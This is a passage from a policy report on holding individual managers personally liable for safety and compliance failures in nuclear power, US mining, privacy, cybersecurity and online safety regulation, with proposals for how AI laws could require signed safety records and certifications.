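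The discovery that less than half an inch of steel was holding back the coolant is enough to explain the new inspections, and two years without selling electricity gave the company a strong reason to look after the next reactor head. The criminal investigation might also have had some influence, since the authorities had been building a case against the company since August 2002. If the prosecutions had an effect, it was more likely on how carefully staff at other plants wrote to the NRC. Testing this would require comparing plants' descriptions of their inspections with the inspection videos, as Holmberg did for one plant, both before and after 2006.

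The sentences were light compared with the maximum, and the cases were slow. Nearly ten years passed between the first letter and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Geisen's appeal. For most engineers, losing their career was probably the larger deterrent, and the NRC can impose that penalty without a jury.

### Other action against individuals

The NRC still uses its power over individuals, and it has repeated the deliberate misconduct rule in Part 53, a newer set of regulations for licensing reactors. A few cases cannot show how often the NRC acts, but they give some idea of whom it acts against.

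The NRC recently banned David Huey, a former manager at Titan Inspections, from licensed work for three years from 12 December 2024 for knowingly having a radiographer work without the required backup, according to PolicyRisk's *In the Matter of David Huey; Order* (2025). In an earlier case, the NRC found that the president and owner of a company called GEC had deliberately used radioactive material on 22 occasions without filing the required paperwork (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014). He had directed the work himself, so the NRC did not have to trace knowledge of the violations up a long chain of command.

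The NRC has had more difficulty when a case depends on a manager's reasons. It issued an immediately effective order against Shea, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, for dismissing an employee who had raised concerns. A tribunal suspended the order's immediate effect by two votes to one, according to Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*. The majority required evidence of what Shea actually knew, and rejected the staff's argument that it was enough for a reasonable person to believe the accusation. An AI law that punished individual managers for retaliating against whistleblowers would face the same problem, because a manager who dismisses a critic usually gives another reason.

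## Reaching managers below the top in US mines

The NRC had to prove that David Geisen knew the Davis-Besse letters were wrong to ban him from the nuclear industry, and its own tribunal decided that the agency had not done so. The standard is lower under section 110(c) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, which lets the government fine a manager who had reason to know of a violation and did nothing about it. Section 110(c) has been used against far more people than any of the regimes described so far, usually to impose fines of a few thousand dollars each.

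### Who can be liable

A mining company is liable for any violation of a safety standard, whether or not it was at fault. Under section 110(c) of the Act, any director, officer or mine agent who "knowingly authorized, ordered, or carried out" the company's violation personally faces the same civil penalties, fines and imprisonment as a mine operator.

A mine agent is anyone responsible for operating all or part of a mine or for supervising its miners. In practice, this means foremen, plant managers and other supervisors, according to Fisher Phillips' *Limited Liability Company*. Agent status depends on what a person does, not on their job title, so a company cannot protect a foreman by calling him a coordinator. A miner who only carries out a foreman's order is not an agent.

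The Act refers to agents of a "corporation", and managers at limited liability companies (LLCs), which were rare when it passed in 1977, argued for years that it did not cover them. The Labor Department announced in 2006 that it would treat LLCs as corporations, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2014. Martin (2014), in *Mike Sumpter v. Secretary of Labor*, reasoned that Congress had wanted to reach the people running the mine despite the corporate form, and that an LLC shields those people just as a corporation does. Partnerships remain outside the rule because of an earlier decision.

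The court also deferred to a government agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Anyone drafting an AI law should therefore list the legal forms it covers, including LLCs such as Google, rather than rely on a court to interpret a term broadly.

### What counts as knowing

The leading test for whether a person acted knowingly comes from a 1981 case against Kenny Richardson, decided by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that hears disputes under the Act. A person acts knowingly if he is in a position to protect miners and fails to act on information that gives him "knowledge or reason to know" of the violation. He does not have to know that the law forbids it. Suppose a foreman reads in the morning report that coal dust is piling up under a conveyor belt. If nobody tells him it has been cleared, he has reason to know in the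 afternoon that it is still there.

Read literally, this test could make managers liable for ordinary forgetfulness, so in 1992 the review commission limited personal liability to aggravated conduct, meaning something worse than ordinary negligence. The line between aggravated conduct and ordinary negligence is hard to draw. In *Freeman United Coal Mining Company* (1997), a federal appeals court accepted the "reason to know" standard but cancelled the penalties against two managers over a collapsed walkway. Judge Wald, dissenting, thought the evidence amply showed that both had reason to know of the danger, since it was not the first such collapse at the mine.

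A recent case from Utah shows how the test works for a manager who is not at the scene. In August 2020, the side wall of a tunnel burst at Canyon Fuel's Skyline mine, burying a miner, Bryce Adams, up to his torso and fracturing his skull. Mining companies must call the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) within 15 minutes of when they know or should know of an injury that could reasonably cause death. Nobody called, but an inspector who visited the next morning noticed a stretcher outside the safety manager's office and asked about it.

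Shane Allred, the shift foreman, was designated to make the call. He was working almost half an hour away when he heard that Adams was covered in coal. He "assumed the worst" and sent for an ambulance, but wanted to see the injuries himself before deciding whether to report them. Michael Cooper, the safety manager, was at home 65 miles away. He asked whether the injury was life-threatening, but the mine's communication centre could not tell him. Allred later told him it was not.

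MSHA sought penalties from five employees, and a judge upheld two of them. He reduced Allred's from $4,000 to $1,000 because Allred had been frank at the hearing, and Cooper's from $4,300 to $1,500 because the company had trained him badly. *Secretary of Labor v. Canyon Fuel Company, LLC* (Jordan, Baker and Marvit, 2026) upheld both. The three commissioners thought the men would have learned of the head injury if they had inquired properly. The commission's chair, Rajkovich, agreed about Allred but would have cleared Cooper, who had asked about the injury more than once and had heard nothing that clearly made it reportable.

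Rajkovich's argument is stronger, at least if personal liability is meant for conduct worse than negligence. The majority found the company's failure to report aggravated, but did not discuss aggravated conduct in its reasons for holding the two men liable. The case also shows the advantage of a precise duty. The rule set a deadline and the company had named the person who had to call, so the only real dispute was about what the two men should have realised. An AI law that requires developers to report serious incidents could include both a deadline and a named person responsible for reporting.

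### From inspection to penalty

The Oak Grove mine in Alabama released more than a million cubic feet of methane a day, and its ventilation system had to carry the gas away before it could explode. An examiner had to walk through the system once a week and take measurements at fixed points. In mid-December 2009 the pumps that kept the tunnels dry began to fail, and by the end of the month water was blocking the examiner's route.

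On 30 December an MSHA inspector issued a citation for the missed examinations and gave the company until the next day to correct the problem. The company restarted its main coal-cutting machine on 4 January without telling MSHA. Another inspector, Edward Boylen, arrived the following day and could not get through the water either. He also found that the pressure reading at the exhaust fan had almost doubled since mid-December, a sign that something was restricting airflow. When he met the managers on 6 January, Mike Sumpter, the acting superintendent, told him that nobody had checked 11 of the measuring points since the water rose. Boylen went underground, found water up to his chest, and issued an order that stopped production in that part of the mine.

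An inspector who writes up a serious violation must fill in a form saying whether any mine agent may have known about it. If MSHA's district manager thinks the form justifies it, a special investigator interviews witnesses and collects records. Headquarters reviews any recommended penalty, with advice from the Labor Department's lawyers where needed. At Oak Grove, this process led to petitions in April 2012 against Sumpter and the general mine foreman, Rex Hartzell. MSHA proposed penalties of $14,300 for Sumpter and $14,100 for Hartzell, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (2013).

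Both men contested the penalties before an administrative law judge in January 2013. They admitted knowing that the examiners could not reach the measuring points, but said they had believed the ventilation was working safely. The judge held them liable that September, and the appeals court upheld his decision in August 2014. Martin replied that accepting such a defence would let managers substitute their personal opinions for the safety standards. Because the rule was so specific, the government did not have to show that the ventilation was dangerous or that anyone thought it was, which made the case much easier to prove than Geisen's. By contrast, an AI executive accused of releasing an "unsafe" model could make the whole case an argument about what he had believed.

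The case took more than four and a half years. MSHA waited 27 months before seeking penalties from the two men, and for most of that time the company was contesting the order that the penalties depended on, as the Department of Labor's *Brief for Respondent the Secretary of Labor, MSHA* (2014) records.

### How many cases, and how much money

The best figures come from a 2013 audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *MSHA Can Improve Its Section 110 Special Investigations Process*.

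| Period | Special investigations | Penalties proposed against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2010 to 2012 | 888 | $1,651,490 |
| Fiscal year 2012 alone | 292 | $861,620 |

Penalties averaged about $1,860 per investigation over the three years and about $2,950 in 2012 alone. Many investigations end without a penalty, so the average for people who received one must be higher.

Individual cases fit this pattern. In one, the Labor Department sought $42,600 from Saiia Construction and $3,000 and $3,300 from two of its people, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. In another, Star Mine paid $300,000 and its agent Rory Williams paid $10,000 in a settlement that took account of the company's insolvency and the victims' needs (Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission). Some employers pay these fines for their managers. The law firm Ogletree Deakins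 points out that a finding of liability can still hold back a supervisor's career and weaken his authority on safety. For many supervisors, this probably matters more than the money.

MSHA's 888 special investigations in three years far outnumber the 19 investigations into senior managers that the FCA began between January 2023 and July 2025, but they are few compared with the number of violations. MSHA issued 128,225 citations in 2005, so if the total was similar in 2012, only about one citation in 440 led to a special investigation. Most citations concern minor matters or conditions that no manager knew about, but the Inspector General's audit also found signs that MSHA was short of capacity. MSHA missed at least one of its own deadlines in 65 of 93 sampled cases, and the number of cases waiting for review at headquarters rose from 97 in April 2010 to 142 in April 2013.

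Section 110(c) cases are delayed partly because the same investigators also handle complaints from miners who say their employer punished them for raising safety concerns. The law requires them to start on those complaints within 15 days but sets no deadline for section 110(c) cases, so investigators put the complaints first.

The audit does not report how many cases became criminal. MSHA's lawyers refer only "certain cases" to the Justice Department, which must then prove that the violation was wilful. A first offence carries up to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and a repeat offence up to five years and $500,000, according to Empire Safety Services' *MSHA Penalty Increases for 2024*. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* explains that section 110(c) extends this crime to directors, officers and mine agents who knowingly authorised, ordered or carried out the violation.

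### The signed examination record

The examination book is the closest thing in mining to a personal certificate. In an underground coal mine, a qualified examiner must check the working areas for gas, unstable roof and other hazards before each shift, and more remote areas weekly. The examiner writes down any hazards and signs the record, and a foreman or another mine official countersigns it.

The examiner signs for something he did himself, in a particular place and within the last few hours, so he has no need to add "as far as I know". The countersignature is useful because it proves that the examiner's findings reached somebody with the power to act. At Oak Grove, Hartzell had countersigned records showing that examiners had missed the measuring points for weeks, so he could hardly have denied knowing. In an older case, a mine manager named Deshetty had signed reports that a conveyor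 belt needed cleaning but had not confirmed that anyone had cleaned it. An inspector found deposits up to 36 inches deep, and the judge fined Deshetty $1,500 (Melick, 1993, *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket KENT 92-549*).

An AI developer could keep a similar book. The engineer who ran a test for dangerous capabilities would sign the result, including anything that went wrong, and the manager with authority to delay the model would countersign it. These signed entries would give a prosecutor much better evidence than an annual certificate from the chief executive, and would be easier to produce.

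Section 110(f) of the Act punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a record that the law requires, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. An examiner who writes that the roof is sound when he knows it is not therefore risks a longer sentence than a foreman who wilfully leaves the roof unsupported, who faces up to one year for a first offence. This ranking is odd, but it has a practical justification, since inspectors and miners on the next shift rely on these records.

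Managers could avoid trouble by leaving hazards out of the records. MSHA treats this as a violation by the company. In a case about the mine operator Mach, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (2013) held that a failure to record hazards was an "unwarrantable failure", the Act's term for a company's aggravated conduct. But inspectors can only find an omission if they see the hazard themselves or find another document that mentions it.

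### The Upper Big Branch prosecutions

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. MSHA investigators found that staff had recorded hazards in the company's internal production books but left them out of the official examination books, and that guards had routinely warned people underground when inspectors arrived.

Prosecutors started with people close to the mine and worked upwards.

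| Defendant | Position | Crime | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Harrah | Acted as a foreman without a licence | Falsifying examination records and lying to investigators | 10 months |
| Hughie Elbert Stover | Head of security | Lying to investigators and trying to have records destroyed | 3 years |
| Gary May | Mine superintendent | Conspiring to obstruct safety inspectors | 21 months |
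| David Hughart | Head of a group of other Massey mines | Conspiring to obstruct inspectors and to violate safety standards | 3 years and 6 months |
| Don Blankenship | Chief executive of Massey | Conspiring to violate safety standards wilfully | 1 year |

Harrah, May and Hughart pleaded guilty, while juries convicted Stover and Blankenship. May admitted arranging for an examination record to be falsified. Hughart committed his crimes at other mines, but his account of how Massey operated helped prosecutors pursue more senior managers.

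Blankenship is one of the few chief executives of large companies whom a jury has convicted of a workplace safety crime. Prosecutors argued that he had agreed to run the mine in a way that he knew would break the safety rules, by refusing to provide enough staff and time to follow them. They did not try to prove that he had caused the explosion. Few executives leave as much evidence of what they knew as he did. He received daily reports of the violations at the mine, and a senior safety official had warned him in a memorandum about the attitude that Massey could simply pay the fines. Jurors also heard some of the many telephone calls he had recorded himself.

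In December 2015, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to violate safety standards, a misdemeanour. It acquitted him of three felonies that together carried up to 30 years in prison. One was conspiring to obstruct inspectors, and the other two concerned allegedly false statements to the SEC and investors, made after the Upper Big Branch disaster, that Massey did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with every regulation at all times. The judge gave him the maximum sentence for the misdemeanour, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

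Jurors did not explain the acquittals, but the statements to investors described the company's attitude, which is hard to prove false. A company can break hundreds of rules while somebody there sincerely tries to follow them. The charge that succeeded depended on specific standards and on reports showing that the mine kept violating them. If an AI certificate said that the company "takes safety seriously", a prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving it false as with the statements in the SEC charges.

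The sentences also show a drawback of making the basic offence a misdemeanour. Blankenship had the most power of the five but served less time than three of his subordinates were sentenced to. This was because they had lied to the authorities or obstructed them, while he was convicted only of endangering miners.

### Whether personal liability made mines safer

MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* reports that mining deaths fell from 248 in 1978, the agency's first year under the Act, to 34 in 2019. Very little of this decline can be confidently credited to section 110(c). The Act also required frequent inspections, raised company penalties and let inspectors close dangerous parts of a mine immediately, and mining technology changed a great deal over those four decades. Coal mine managers had already faced similar personal liability under a 1969 law, so there is no single starting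 date from which to measure its effect.

The years with the best figures on individual penalties have the same problem. Starting in 2010, MSHA also conducted "impact inspections" of mines with poor records and revised its procedure for mines with a pattern of violations. Joseph Main, then the head of MSHA, credited these measures with the improvement in compliance, according to ISHN's *MSHA's Main*. He had an interest in saying so, but inspections are at least as plausible a cause as the small risk of a personal fine.

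Evidence on company penalties is hardly better. When MSHA proposed raising them, some commenters complained that it had not shown that higher penalties improve compliance. One pointed out that citations had risen from 110,038 to 121,225 in the year after an earlier penalty increase, as MSHA (2007) acknowledged. The rise could mean that penalties do not deter violations, or that inspectors were looking harder.

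A better test, which nobody appears to have carried out, would take mines with similar serious violations and compare later accident rates where MSHA penalised a manager personally with rates where it penalised only the company. MSHA presumably pursues managers in the worst cases, so the comparison would need to allow for that. Researchers could also use the exemption for partnerships, although mines run by partnerships are probably smaller than most. For now, the case for section 110(c) depends on the reasonable but unproven assumption that supervisors take more care when they could be fined themselves.

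### Whether it punishes the wrong people

Critics object that section 110(c) falls mainly on foremen. No official breakdown by rank is available, but the decided cases support the objection. Those held liable include a shift foreman, a general foreman, a safety manager, an acting superintendent and a mine manager, and the review commission also ruled against the general manager of a quarry (Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket CENT 95-214-M*, 1997). All of them worked at or for a particular mine, and none set the production targets or maintenance budget for a whole company.

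One reply is that these managers are best placed to prevent an accident. Hartzell did not decide how many pumps Oak Grove could afford, but he was in charge of all the underground work and knew that the machine was cutting coal while the measuring points were under water. A foreman who faces a personal fine can also give that as a reason to refuse when his superiors tell him to keep going. These are good reasons to punish foremen as well as executives, but not to spare executives. Congress plainly did not intend to spare them, since the section lists directors and officers before agents.

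The law can reach the top, as it did with Blankenship, but that took 29 deaths, a long investigation and recordings he had made of his own calls. For routine violations, the "reason to know" standard helps the government less the higher a manager is in the company, because a manager has reason to know only what the information he has suggests. The commissioners divided even over Cooper, the safety manager of a single mine, because he had been 65 miles away and had relied on what the foreman told him.

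Blankenship was different mainly because he received reports of the violations every day. An AI law could deliberately put an executive in the same position by requiring developers to report every failed safety test and every bypassed safeguard to a named executive, who would have to record what he did about each one.

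## Executive signatures in privacy, cybersecurity and online safety

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required a software company to give its chief executive regular compliance reports like those Don Blankenship had received. The chief executive had to sign a certificate based on the reports.

### The Facebook order

The FTC accused Facebook, now called Meta, of breaking a 2012 order about its users' privacy. Without admitting the allegations, Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which took effect in 2020. The settlement also resolved any claim that Facebook's officers and directors had broken the 2012 order before June 2019, so the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, faced liability mainly through the certifications he would sign in future.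 JD Supra noted that two of the five commissioners dissented.

Starting a year after the order took effect, Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that Facebook's privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any material non-compliance it knows of. Once a year, they must certify the same about the order as a whole.

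The order lists what the chief executive may rely on when he signs each quarter:

- his own knowledge
- sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff who run the privacy programme
- the summaries in a quarterly privacy review
- any material issues in the company's incident reports, which it must file when an outside app or business has misused the data of 500 or more users

If a sub-certification is wrong and nothing else on the list of required reading contradicts it, the chief executive may still sign in good conscience. The list protects an honest chief executive better than the section 302 certificate does, because he can prove that he read the required material, but it gives him no reason to look further. A drafter who copies the list should add something that the signatory's own staff do not write, such as the outside assessor's latest findings.

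The "corrected or disclosed" wording lets an executive truthfully sign the second statement while the company still has a serious problem, as long as the FTC knows about it. The first statement has no such exception, so it is unclear whether disclosure is enough if a serious failure is still unrepaired at the end of the quarter. The order provides no alternative form for an executive who cannot sign.

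Other terms make a false certificate easier to detect. An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme every two years and may not base any finding primarily on management's word. Facebook must keep for five years any document it prepares that would "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. The Justice Department receives copies of the certificates. According to the FTC, only a committee of independent directors can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss one who refuses to sign.

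When it announced the settlement, the FTC said that a false certificate would expose the signatories to individual civil and criminal penalties. A settlement cannot create a crime, so prosecutors would presumably use section 1001, the general offence of lying to a federal agency, as they did at Davis-Besse. They would have to prove that the signatory knew the certificate was false. A civil case might be harder, since Facebook was the only defendant and the order describes the chief executive as acting solely in his official capacity.

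Little is known about the order's effect. Nobody appears to have been charged or sued over one of the certificates. The FTC later proposed findings, which Meta contested, that the company had also broken the 2020 order. Meta had promised to cut off an app's access to a user's private data once the user had not used the app for 90 days, but it allegedly kept sharing the data in some cases. The alleged sharing began in April 2018, about three years before the first certificate was due, so it is poor evidence on whether signing works. If the allegation is true, the $5 billion penalty and detailed order did not immediately fix every problem.

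### New York's annual filing

New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other financial companies in the state. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017, and companies have had to file a yearly statement of compliance since February 2018. JD Supra compared the statement to the section 302 certificate under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

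At first, companies could only certify that they complied. According to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It*, a company that discovered any area of non-compliance could not certify for that year, no matter how minor the gap was or how quickly the company fixed it. Under the amendments in NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), every company must now submit one of two filings by 15 April.

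| | Certification | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| What the company states | It materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year. | It did not materially comply with all of the rule. |
| What must support or accompany it | Data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate compliance | A list of every section it did not materially comply with, the nature and extent of each failure, and a timetable for repairs or confirmation that they are complete |
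| Who signs | The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | The same two people |
| How long the company keeps its records | Five years | Five years |

Much of the rule is specific. For example, anyone using a company's information systems must log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The security chief may approve an equally secure alternative, but only in writing and with a review at least once a year. An investigator can therefore check whether the company had multi-factor authentication or written approval for an alternative.

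NYDFS has often cited false filings in its penalties:

| Company | Penalty | Years of improper certificates |
|---|---|---|
| National Securities (2021) | $3 million | 2018 |
| Carnival, a cruise company that also sold insurance (2022) | $5 million and surrender of its insurance licences | 2018 to 2020 |
| Healthplex, a dental insurance agent (2025) | $2 million | 2018 to 2021 |

These details come from Alston & Bird, JD Supra's *New York DFS Penalizes Carnival Cruises*, National Law Review and Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. NYDFS has also fined eight car insurers a total of $19 million. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, from the law firm Wiley, lists improper certificates among the failures that often lead to such penalties.

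In the Carnival and Healthplex cases, NYDFS treated the certificates as improper because of the underlying security failures, and did not need to show that the signatory knew of them. A false filing is therefore easy to establish, but the finding reveals little about the person who signed. Under the 2023 amendments, whether a violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate is one of 16 factors that affect the size of the penalty. Carnival's security chief had signed all three of its certificates, according to Clifford Chance (2022), but the penalty fell on the companies. No public case appears to have penalised a signatory personally.

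The cases also never rested on a false certificate alone. Hackers had broken in, and investigators then found missing controls and late reports, which made the certificates false. The SEC similarly adds false certification charges to fraud cases. The most recent penalties, reported in Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026), were for the security failures themselves. Rocket Mortgage had reported seven incidents late, some by more than a year, and Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without a comprehensive risk assessment.

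Part 500 creates no criminal offence, so a prosecutor would have to charge a signatory under another law. New York has a general offence of knowingly filing a false document with a public office, which a state AI law could build on.

### Admitting non-compliance

The acknowledgment is the most useful idea in the New York rule for fields where full compliance is rare. Suppose 90 of 100 companies have at least one gap in their security. Under the original rule, only ten could truthfully certify. If all 100 certified anyway, NYDFS would learn nothing from the filings, but could accuse any of the 90 of certifying falsely if it had a breach. Executives would come to see the signature as a formality that is risky only if a breach follows.

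With two forms available, an executive who knows of a serious gap can lawfully file on time. One who certifies anyway can no longer claim that the rule left no choice, which should make a knowingly false certificate easier to punish. The regulator also gets a signed list of weaknesses before an attacker finds them, much as investors learned of doubtful accounts from the sworn statements of August 2002.

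The weakness is that a company filing an acknowledgment admits noncompliance in writing, and the rule promises no leniency in return. NYDFS can treat a single failure to meet an obligation as a violation. When it sets a penalty, it weighs good faith and cooperation in the company's favour and false information against it, but an executive can't know in advance how much each will count. A company with a borderline gap therefore has some reason to decide that it "materially complied". The word "materially" is open to the kind of dispute over definitions that defeated the Wilmington Trust prosecution.

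The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that companies that could demonstrate compliance with the rule should be shielded from liability, which NYDFS thought unnecessary. Such a shield would reward the companies with the best documents. It would make more sense to protect companies that admit a gap, for instance by waiving the penalty for any failure that a company discloses before a breach and repairs on schedule. The waiver would have to expire so that a company couldn't keep admitting the same gap every April without fixing it.

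The certificates in the three cases above all covered years before the amendment, so they cannot show whether the new option has made filings more honest. NYDFS does not appear to have published how many companies choose each form. If nearly all of them still certify, companies are probably too afraid to use the acknowledgment. Comparing later breaches at companies that certified and companies that did not would also be useful. An AI certification rule could offer developers the same choice of forms.

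### Naming a manager under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act covers social media, search engines and other services that carry users' content. Parliament attached criminal liability to the narrow duty of answering questions from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom can send a company an information notice demanding documents or data. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), it may also require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that the company complies with the notice. The company chooses the manager and must explain the consequences of being named.

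If the company then commits one of the four offences that Kangs Solicitors summarise, the named manager is also guilty if he or she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it.

| Company's offence | What makes the company guilty | Defence for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Not complying with the notice | Failing to comply, unless this was not reasonably practicable and the company has since taken all reasonable steps | Had been a senior manager for too short a time after the notice to be expected to act |
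| Giving false information | Knowing that it was materially false, or being reckless about it | Was not a senior manager at the time |
| Giving encrypted information | Intending to stop Ofcom from understanding it | Was not a senior manager at the time |
| Destroying, altering or suppressing information | Intending to deprive Ofcom of the correct details | Was not a senior manager at the time |

Managers also have a defence if they did not know the company had named them. The more serious offences carry up to two years in prison.

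The manager can be guilty without knowing about the company's offence. Suppose a company knowingly sends Ofcom a false figure for the number of children using its service, and the named manager believes the figure but never asks where it came from. In the US, she would have a good defence to a charge of lying to a federal agency, but under the Online Safety Act a jury could convict her for not checking. "All reasonable steps" also seems more demanding than the test in the UK senior managers regime, and the penalty is harsher. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) called this form of individual liability "highly unusual" while the bill was in Parliament.

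The duty to answer the regulator's information requests is much easier to perform than making a service safe. A manager can make sure that somebody checks an answer and sends it by the deadline, and it is usually clear afterwards whether that happened. Regulators of frontier developers will depend just as heavily on what the companies tell them, so the offence would transfer well to AI. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* stresses that the Act creates no general criminal liability for directors. Officers can also be guilty if a company commits an offence with their consent or connivance or through their neglect, and Parliament added an offence of ignoring certain Ofcom decisions about children's safety.

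No prosecution of a named manager has come to light. Ofcom certainly uses the notices. By 26 February 2026, it had sent 197 to businesses with US addresses, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). When companies don't answer properly, it has fined them or issued formal decisions against them:

- It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to provide information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, as Wiggin reported. 4chan's lawyer replied that it would obey British censorship laws "when pigs fly".
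- In December 2025 it issued a decision against the provider of Im.ge for failing to comply with two notices, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties*.
- In May 2026 it fined the pornography company Youngtek £100,000 for a late answer, on top of £500,000 for inadequate age checks, according to LNB News' *Ofcom fines Youngtek Solutions £600,000 for UK Online Safety Act 2023 breaches* (2026).

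The 4chan case suggests one reason for the lack of prosecutions. A company that ignores Ofcom's notices will ignore a request to name a manager, and if its managers all live abroad, British police can't easily arrest them. The offence works best against companies with staff in the UK, which are the most likely to answer Ofcom anyway. A British AI law would have the same difficulty with developers that have no British office, although the largest US developers employ people in London.

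Parliament has not followed the same approach in cybersecurity. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, with fines for companies of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, notes that the bill does not explicitly make directors liable. The government relied instead on a voluntary governance code and on letters to the country's 350 largest businesses. The EU's equivalent law, NIS2, makes a company's management body directly responsible for cybersecurity and requires its members to have training. Shelby calls this the most significant difference between the bill and NIS2 and advises British companies to close the gap voluntarily, although the companies that most need this advice are the least likely to follow it.

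### Joe Sullivan and the hidden breach

In November 2016, Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, gave the FTC sworn testimony in its investigation of an earlier Uber data breach. Ten days later, hackers emailed him about a new breach, in which they had taken data on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC was still investigating an earlier breach, but Uber did not tell the agency about this one until a new chief executive disclosed it a year later.

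In October 2022, a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreements had retrospectively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no crime to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this and upheld the convictions in March 2025.

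If Sullivan had told the FTC about the breach in the week he learned of it, Uber might have paid a larger penalty, but it is hard to see what crime he would have committed. Prosecutors did not charge him with running a weak security department. The case therefore gives security chiefs a reason to report bad news, although many of them feared it would do the opposite. That reason applies only where an investigation is already under way or some other duty to report exists, because otherwise a company that quietly pays off hackers might not deceive anyone in particular.

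Prosecutors never charged Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, and the judge questioned this at sentencing. Prosecutors in the Davis-Besse case did not charge the chief executive either. If Uber's chief executive and security chief had both been required to certify to the FTC that the company had disclosed every known breach, each would have had to report this one, refuse to sign, or make a false statement in his own name.

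### SolarWinds and the limits of accounting law

SolarWinds sold network management software to companies and government agencies. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and Tim Brown, its head of security, alleging that they had misled investors about SolarWinds' security and that Brown had signed sub-certifications vouching for security controls he knew were poor.

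In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The SEC had argued that weak passwords and access controls breached a law requiring "internal accounting controls". The judge held that the phrase refers to financial accounting, not cybersecurity. He also dismissed the claim that the company's disclosure controls were defective, because SolarWinds had a system for passing information about incidents to senior people, and misjudging the seriousness of two incidents did not prove that the system was inadequate. He dismissed the claims about what SolarWinds told investors just after the attack as well.

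The fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website survived. The statement described specific practices, including strong passwords and limits on employees' access, while internal messages allegedly showed that staff knew the company was not following them. This made the statement much easier to test than Massey Energy's claim that it strove to comply with every safety rule. But no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent, because the SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025. The SEC said the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

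The dismissed claims sought to punish poor security through a law written for something else. The surviving ones concerned a specific statement that staff allegedly knew was false. A legislature that wants to punish bad security, or bad AI safety testing, has to say so and define the required practices, as New York did with multi-factor authentication. Otherwise, authorities can act only on what people say about their practices. A company can then reduce its legal risk by saying less, unless the law requires it to certify those practices.

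### Whether liability drives people away

Security chiefs reacted to both cases with alarm. Many control neither their budgets nor product releases, and they object that they would take the blame for other people's decisions. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint, 66% said they were concerned about personal liability. BlackFog, another security company, found the same year that 70% of security leaders thought less favourably of the job because of stories about colleagues being held liable.

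These surveys show the worry is common, but not that anyone left. Both companies sell products to worried security chiefs, and people often complain about jobs they keep. Better evidence would be how long vacancies last, what companies pay to fill them and how long security chiefs stay. A researcher could compare these measures at New York's financial companies and at similar companies elsewhere, before and after the 2023 amendment, but nobody appears to have done so. The best hiring evidence from a comparable regime is still what British financial companies told the Treasury about international candidates, and those companies were asking for lighter rules.

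If some candidates do turn the job down, the effect depends on which ones. A security chief who insists on a proper budget before agreeing to sign is using the liability as intended. The liability does harm if capable people leave and someone with less to lose, or less understanding of the risk, takes over. New York helps by also requiring the chief executive to sign the filing, which gives the chief executive a reason to listen when the security chief asks for money.

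The complaint about defensive paperwork is better founded, since these regimes require paperwork. New York companies must keep five years of records to support each filing, and the Facebook order specifies which documents the chief executive must read. Some of this paperwork is valuable because an investigator can compare it with the certificate. It becomes defensive when staff write it to protect the signatory, for example by calling a serious flaw an "opportunity for improvement" so that nobody has to disclose it. Regulators can discourage this by testing a few controls themselves, such as by trying to log in without the second proof of identity, and comparing the results with the certificate.

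## What AI laws and bills have asked people to sign

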